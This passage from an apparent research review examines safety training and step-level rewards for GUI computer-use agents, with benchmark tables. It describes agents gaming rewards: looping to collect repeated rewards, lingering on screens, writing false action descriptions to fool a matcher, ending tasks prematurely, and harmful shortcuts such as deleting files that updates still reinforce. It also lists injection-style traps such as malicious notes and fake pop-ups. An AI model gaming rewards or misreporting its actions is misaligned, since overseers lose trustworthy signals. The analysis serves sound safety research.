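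| Malicious note | Extra instructions in a note containing the real task | Running a harmless imitation of a dangerous command |

Most of these are traps that an attacker might set, while OSGuard's tasks involve accidents during ordinary work. SCOPE's results are therefore only indirect evidence about problems like the overwritten CSV. The detectors can also be too strict. For example, a click anywhere inside a fake pop-up counts as a violation, apparently even if the agent was trying to close it.

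The researchers collected rollouts from a stronger model and filtered them by the product of their completion and safety scores. The product works well here because a filter only has to separate fully good rollouts from the rest. They kept 2,199 demonstrations of ordinary tasks and 460 in which the model recognized a hazard and still finished the task. They also added 81 refusals of requests that were harmful or could not be completed safely. They trained the agent on these examples, then used reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks.

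The table shows success on OSWorld and the share of attacks avoided on OS-BLIND, Ding and colleagues' benchmark of harmless-looking requests.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | OSWorld success | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary demonstrations | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary and hazard demonstrations | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary demonstrations and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary demonstrations and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
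| All three types | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three types, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Nearly all of the safety gain came from the 81 refusals, which were only 3% of the examples. When trained without them, the agent avoided 13.0% of attacks, even though it had seen 460 demonstrations of getting past hazards and more than a third of OS-BLIND's tasks involve phishing or pop-ups. This may be partly because some of these tasks can't be completed harmlessly. For example, if the user asks the agent to sign in to a phishing site, the agent should refuse.

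The hazard demonstrations seem to have helped the agent stay useful, since OSWorld success fell when extra refusals replaced them. The other differences in OSWorld success between demonstration sets are too small to interpret with confidence because each score comes from 361 tasks.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the avoidance score counts any rollout in which the harm didn't happen, including those where the agent failed by accident. Such failures probably explain little of the 66.3%. Ding and colleagues found that the open models they tested never explicitly refused, so those models avoided attacks only by accident, and they avoided just 1% to 6% in Kang and colleagues' comparison. It is less clear how often SCOPE refused when it could have finished safely, because Kang and colleagues don't report how often it attempted a task without refusing, which Ding and colleagues do measure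 for the agents they tested.

Reinforcement learning raised OSWorld success by 4.5 points and lowered attack avoidance by 2 points, a drop of six tasks out of 300 that could easily be chance. The reward in this stage did not account for hazards, and the training had no term to keep the model close to its earlier behavior. The agent still avoided attacks, which is encouraging, but the run lasted at most 100 updates with four tasks in each. A longer run, or one on tasks where a harmful route was quicker, might gradually undo what the agent learned from the refusals.

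## Rewards for individual steps

An outcome reward gives every action in a rollout the same credit. If an agent finds the right report, deletes an unrelated file and then emails the report, the deletion gets as much credit as the search. The agent also learns nothing from a task when every rollout fails, even if it did everything except press Send in one of them. Step rewards, which score intermediate actions or subgoals, could help with both problems.

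But a design can achieve one of these aims without the other. To help an agent learn from rare success, a design only has to score better attempts higher than worse ones most of the time. To discourage shortcuts, it must still score honest work higher after the agent has spent thousands of rollouts finding out what earns reward. Research on step rewards for GUI agents mostly pursues the first aim. Hu and colleagues describe a tension between the two, since sparse rewards hinder learning and overly dense ones lead to reward hacking.

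### Actions, milestones and groups of actions

The simplest step reward scores every action separately. For the emailed report, a judge might give 1 for clicking "Attach" and 0 for opening the wrong folder. But one screen often doesn't show whether an action was useful, because that depends on what the agent does next.

A milestone is a checkable point on the way to the result. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026), which covers phone agents, checks milestones against a log of the rollout. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a subgoal if it meets two conditions. It must have taken an action after seeing the subgoal's first screen, and at any point in the rollout it must have clicked an expected item or reached a screen that belongs to a later subgoal on a reference path. The agent gets the reward for the last subgoal only if a judge decides that the whole task succeeded. An agent that opens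 the right screens without finishing the task can therefore get every reward except the last.

The third option is to score groups of consecutive actions that serve one subgoal, such as all the clicks needed to attach the file. The judge can then use the later actions in a group to assess the earlier ones. (The Universal Verifier's process score is none of these, since it is a single number for the whole rollout.)

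### Collecting the same reward repeatedly

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for sending the report and 0.2 for each new message it opens. Opening one message and sending the report gets it 1.2. If it can close the message and open another, it gets the same 1.2 from six openings and 1.4 from seven, without ever sending the report.

This problem is much older than GUI agents. In the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned reward for progress toward a goal, and learned to ride in a loop. Rewards from a model judge can have the same weakness. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a paper on training agents that call tools, gives the example of a judge that looks for repeated attempts to fix a problem and retest. An agent could satisfy this judge by running the same test command several times.

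*Lean4AgenticRL* adds programs that detect such patterns, including consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing. They score each tool call −1 or 0, so the agent can't earn reward by exploiting the checks. However, because every extra call risks a penalty, the agent may learn to stop early unless the reward for finishing is large enough to outweigh that risk.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add step rewards without changing which behavior is best. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that estimates how promising each state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

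F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. In the email example, Φ could be 0.2 while a message is open and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, opening a message earns 0.2 and closing it costs 0.2, so six rounds earn nothing.

The terms cancel in the same way along any path. Over a rollout of T steps, the discounted extras add up to

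[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

When the extra rewards in a rollout are added up, each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Rollouts of one task start from the same state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for all of them. If the potential is also zero whenever a rollout ends, the extra rewards change every rollout's total by the same amount and can't affect which behavior is best.

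The guarantee therefore holds only if the original reward stays in place, Φ depends only on the state, and the added rewards use the same γ as the training objective. The potential must also be zero at the end of every rollout, including when the agent runs out of steps. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward can change which behavior is best.

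Milestone rewards that are given only once can meet the second condition if the state includes a record of completed milestones. The record is needed because each reward depends on whether the agent has already received it. *PlatoLTL* (2026), which isn't about GUIs, defines its potential over both the environment's state and the agent's progress through a sequence of subgoals. With γ = 1 and Φ equal to 0.2 times the number of milestones reached, the agent earns 0.2 for its first visit to each milestone and nothing for later visits.

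Even so, once-only milestones usually fail the last condition, because the agent keeps the milestone rewards when the rollout ends. Suppose one route always reaches four milestones but never finishes the task, while another skips the milestones and finishes half the time. With the outcome reward alone, the routes average 0 and 0.5. If each milestone adds 0.2, they average 0.8 and 0.5, so the agent gets more reward from the route that never finishes.

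Subtracting the milestone rewards at the end restores the guarantee but removes much of the benefit. Each rollout's total is then just its outcome reward, so a version of GRPO that compares totals would learn the same thing as it would without milestones. This shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns credit step by step. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several such algorithms, the shaping produces the same updates as starting the agent with value estimates based on Φ, so it works as a hint about which states are promising.

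The guarantee also doesn't correct flaws in the original reward. If a checker accepts an empty file, an agent still gains as much as before by creating one. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which covers web agents, acknowledges that practical methods, including its own, give up the guarantee to make learning easier. None of the GUI methods below has it either.

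### Comparisons with an outcome reward

Four GUI studies each trained the same agent with an outcome reward alone and with step rewards. *GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) scored individual actions. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used a method called ADMIRE to reward milestones. *StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tracked whether the things a task mentions were on the screen and looked for the steps that made progress. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored actions together with the subgoals they served. The table gives success rates in percent.

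| Step reward | Test tasks | Before training | Outcome reward only | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Shepherd | AndroidWorld | 32.8 | 37.0 | 40.5 |
| ADMIRE | AndroidWorld | 32.8 | 39.7 | 44.0 |
| StainFlow | AndroidWorld | 48.3 | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| Adaptive groups | Three OSWorld applications | 22.6 | 30.4 | 34.5 |

The gains over the outcome reward are modest. On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, GUI-Shepherd's advantage is four tasks and ADMIRE's is five. Each result also comes from the method's own developers. Still, step rewards probably do help agents learn, since all four differences favor them and Hao and colleagues got a similar result when they tested a simplified version of ADMIRE, which reached 57.8%.

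None of the four studies counted shortcuts. For ADMIRE, StainFlow and adaptive groups, the benchmark's checkers supplied the outcome reward in training and also scored the test, so a shortcut that passed a checker would have raised the success rate. GUI-Shepherd didn't use the checkers in its reward, so their scores served as a separate audit, which confirmed that the agent improved.

### GUI-Shepherd: a score for every action

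Human annotators labeled whether each of about 52,000 actions helped complete the instruction. GPT-4o wrote explanations for the labels, and Chen and colleagues trained a judge on both. During the agent's training, the reward at each step was the judge's score plus a term for correct formatting. PPO, the training algorithm, credited each action with its own reward and later ones.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the agent finished the task. If each approved action earned 1 and the rest earned 0, fifteen approved actions would earn three times as much as five, even if the five had completed the task. Discounting would narrow the difference. The judge should reject pointless actions, which is the main protection against stalling, and the rise in success suggests that it mostly did.

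However, the comparison with the outcome reward isn't quite even, because half of the labeled actions came from AndroidWorld's own environment. Training with the judge therefore used human knowledge of those apps.

Label quality mattered in a related use, where the judge picked the best of three proposed actions while the agent worked. A judge trained on human labels judged 94.9% of held-out actions correctly and raised the agent's success rate from 32.8% to 36.2%. A judge trained on GPT-4o's labels, with the better of two prompts, judged 89.7% correctly and raised the success rate to 34.4%, which is only two tasks fewer than with human labels.

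### ADMIRE: milestones from the agent's own successes

ADMIRE starts from a successful rollout. GPT-4o turns it into an ordered list of milestones, such as clicking the search button, and revises the list when the agent finds a better route. A small language model compares a description of each action with the next milestone. If the similarity exceeds 0.75, the agent earns the similarity score as a reward and moves on to the following milestone, so it can't be rewarded for the same milestone twice or for milestones out of order.

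In a successful rollout, only the steps that reach a milestone earn this extra reward. In a failed rollout, every step earns a reward equal to the share of milestones the rollout reached, and milestone steps earn a further bonus. The milestone reward's weight starts at 0.3 and slowly shrinks during training. A step in a failed rollout can therefore earn at most 0.45, compared with at least 1 for a correctly formatted step in a successful rollout.

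Giving milestone rewards a small weight prevents near misses from outranking successes in the same group. But when all the rollouts in a group fail, the weight has no effect, because it multiplies every reward in the group and cancels when GRPO divides by their standard deviation, σ. A rollout that reaches four of five milestones then gets a strong positive advantage if the others reach two. All its steps get that advantage, including any that did damage.

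Another possible weakness is that the matching uses the description of an action rather than the screen. If the agent writes that description, it could learn to report clicking the search button while clicking something else. Even on ordinary examples, the matching agreed with human labels only 81.3% of the time. GPT-4o reached 85.4% but took about 70 times as long.

Zheng and colleagues discuss reward hacking but don't measure it. Their closest evidence is that success fell when they raised the milestone weight to 0.9, which they attribute to the intermediate rewards overshadowing the goal. They also tried GPT-4o as a judge of every step. With this judge, a 7-billion-parameter agent had a success rate of 36.2%, lower than with the outcome reward alone. A 3-billion-parameter agent completed one more task with the judge than with the outcome reward.

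ADMIRE's benefit on long tasks is less certain than the percentages make it look. Of AndroidWorld's 21 hard tasks, the larger agent succeeded on four (19.0%) with ADMIRE and two (9.5%) with the outcome reward.

### StainFlow: evidence on the screen

A fixed list of milestones can miss progress made by another route. StainFlow instead lists items, such as an app or a contact, that are named or implied in the instruction and that a model can recognize in a screenshot. Each item has a visibility score that rises when the item appears and fades when it disappears. Steps where a score is high or changes become candidate key steps.

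For each candidate, a model gathers related screenshots from anywhere in the rollout and decides whether the step established something new. The step's reward is

0.4 × average visibility + 0.6 × key step

where the last term is 1 for a confirmed key step and 0 otherwise. Hao and colleagues compare these rewards across all steps in the group and add half of the resulting advantage to the ordinary outcome advantage.

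An agent can earn the key-step part of the reward only once for the same progress, but it can keep earning the visibility part for as long as the right things stay on the screen. The published formula calculates visibility from the screenshot before the action, so a wrong click gets the same visibility credit as a right one.

Unusually, Hao and colleagues report how much reward failed rollouts earned. With visibility alone, steps averaged 0.62 in failed rollouts and 0.85 in successful ones. Adding the key steps lowered the average to 0.41 for failures but only to 0.78 for successes. These figures don't measure shortcuts, since an honest attempt that fails near the end should also earn some reward, but they show why visibility is a poor reward by itself. The success rate was 56.0% with visibility alone and 60.3% with the full method using the same verifier.

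The trained agent also took fewer steps, averaging 18.4 compared with 21.7 before training. If it had learned to linger on relevant screens, its rollouts would probably have become longer.

### Adaptive groups: a useful action toward a useful subgoal

Shang and colleagues' judge reads the instruction and the agent's text, then divides the finished rollout into consecutive groups of actions with a common subgoal. It scores each action on whether it worked and whether it helped the subgoal. It scores each group in the same way, based on whether the subgoal was achieved and helped the task. The reward for an action is

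action score × group score

If the agent efficiently formats a slide that didn't need formatting, each action might score 0.8 and the group 0.2, for a reward of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. As in StainFlow, the method adds half of the step advantage to the outcome advantage.

Multiplying the two scores instead of adding them makes the judge much stricter. On a benchmark of human-labeled actions, it approved 26% of the bad actions, down from 47%, but it also rejected 12% of the good actions, up from 3%.

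Shang and colleagues also trained an agent on OSWorld with SeekJudge's step scores, which had given inconsistent results in Wan and colleagues' own study. The agent reached 31.4% success, only one percentage point more than with the outcome reward alone. The success rates given here for these agents are means over three runs, which are more reliable than the single-run results, which are higher for every method.

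### PRO-CUA and GSAR: replacing the outcome checker

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains web agents on live websites, which don't come with checkers, using step scores alone. The agent first works through tasks on these sites. For each screen the agent reached, *PRO-CUA* then samples several possible next actions without carrying them out. A model judge marks each proposed action as useful or not, and GRPO compares the proposals for that screen.

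Scores are not summed over a rollout, so the agent can't gain by collecting the same reward many times. It can still learn a bad habit if the judge regularly ranks that habit above the alternatives. The judge also has to predict each action's effect, because its input doesn't include the next screen.

PRO-CUA raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate on WebVoyager from 27.5% to 42.4%. Rewarding only actions that matched those in the agent's own successful rollouts gave 34.7%. On Online-Mind2Web, that simpler reward did slightly better, with 29.9% against PRO-CUA's 28.8%. GPT-5 judged success in all these tests, so any failed attempt it wrongly passed would count as a success. He et al. did not count how often the agent took shortcuts.

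In a smaller comparison, a judge's general leniency made little difference. One judge approved more than 70% of proposed actions and another about half, but the agents succeeded on 36.6% and 36.8% of tasks. GRPO subtracts the average reward, so raising every action's score equally does no harm. The result doesn't cover a judge that is lenient only toward certain wrong actions.

*GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at false passes. The method marks the important elements on the final screen of a successful rollout and shows this image to a judge, along with the agent's current screen and past actions. The judge can check after any action, but it decides only whether the task is complete, so GSAR is closer to an outcome judge than to a step reward.

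On AndroidWorld, training with GSAR raised success from 26.7% to 30.2%, and training with the benchmark's own rules raised it to 32.8%, or three more tasks than GSAR. Like PRO-CUA, the study measured success and did not count shortcuts by the trained agents.

Zhang and colleagues also tested StepCritic, an earlier judge that uses the action history without a picture of the goal. It rarely rejected real successes but accepted many failures. When they used it to train agents on their own set of phone tasks, the rewards were too high and the agents did worse than those trained with GSAR.

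According to its own paper, GSAR may reward an agent that was asked a question before it has given the right answer. GSAR also has only one picture of success, so it could reject an agent that finished the task another way.

### Whether step rewards discourage shortcuts

Step rewards can expose a bad route to an acceptable result. A judge that reads every step can penalize an agent for deleting a file on the way to emailing a report, which a checker that tests only for the email would miss. Step scores might also catch an agent that stops too soon. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), an agent with sparse feedback learned to choose "complete" prematurely, and its reward rose quickly while its rollouts became much shorter. Mostly limiting the agent to clicks stopped this, but a judge that rejected premature endings might have done so without removing the "complete" action.

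However, a shortcut with a low step score can still be reinforced. StainFlow and the adaptive-group method both add half of the step advantage to the outcome advantage. Suppose the steps in a group have an average score of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the judge gives the deletion 0. Its step advantage is −2, which lowers its total advantage by 1. The table shows the total if the checker passes the rollout.

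| Rollouts in the group that pass | Outcome advantage | Total for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | +0.73 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | +1.65 |

In these examples, the update never discourages the deletion, even when the judge correctly gives it the lowest possible score. On harder tasks, where few rollouts pass, the update still encourages it. Giving the step scores more weight would change this, but it would also make the judge's mistakes more harmful. On a second benchmark, Shang and colleagues' judge found 57% of the wrong steps, but about 70% of the steps it flagged were fine.

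The main objection to step rewards is that they give the agent many more judgments to exploit. Eight rollouts of 15 steps receive 120 step scores but only eight outcome scores. GUI-Shepherd's judge was right about 94.9% of actions, but if its errors were independent, about 54% of 15-step rollouts would contain at least one error. As with outcome graders, the dangerous errors are the ones the agent can trigger repeatedly, like the approval for rerunning a test.

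Stricter judges still approve some bad actions, and they can reject more good ones. With one set of instructions, GPT-5 approved 38% of the bad actions in Shang and colleagues' first benchmark and rejected 8% of the good ones. With a stricter set, it approved 14% of the bad actions but rejected 35% of the good ones.

StainFlow's training record is consistent with both views. The average step reward rose from about 0.5 to 0.65 over 70 updates. If the average step rewards for successful and failed rollouts had stayed at the values Hao and colleagues report, the improvement in test success would explain only about 0.04 of that rise. The agent may have succeeded more often in training than on the test, or made more real progress in the rollouts it failed. It may also have learned to raise the judge's scores without making more progress. Plotting the step reward for failed rollouts over time,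 and having people review some of those whose scores rose most, would help distinguish these explanations.
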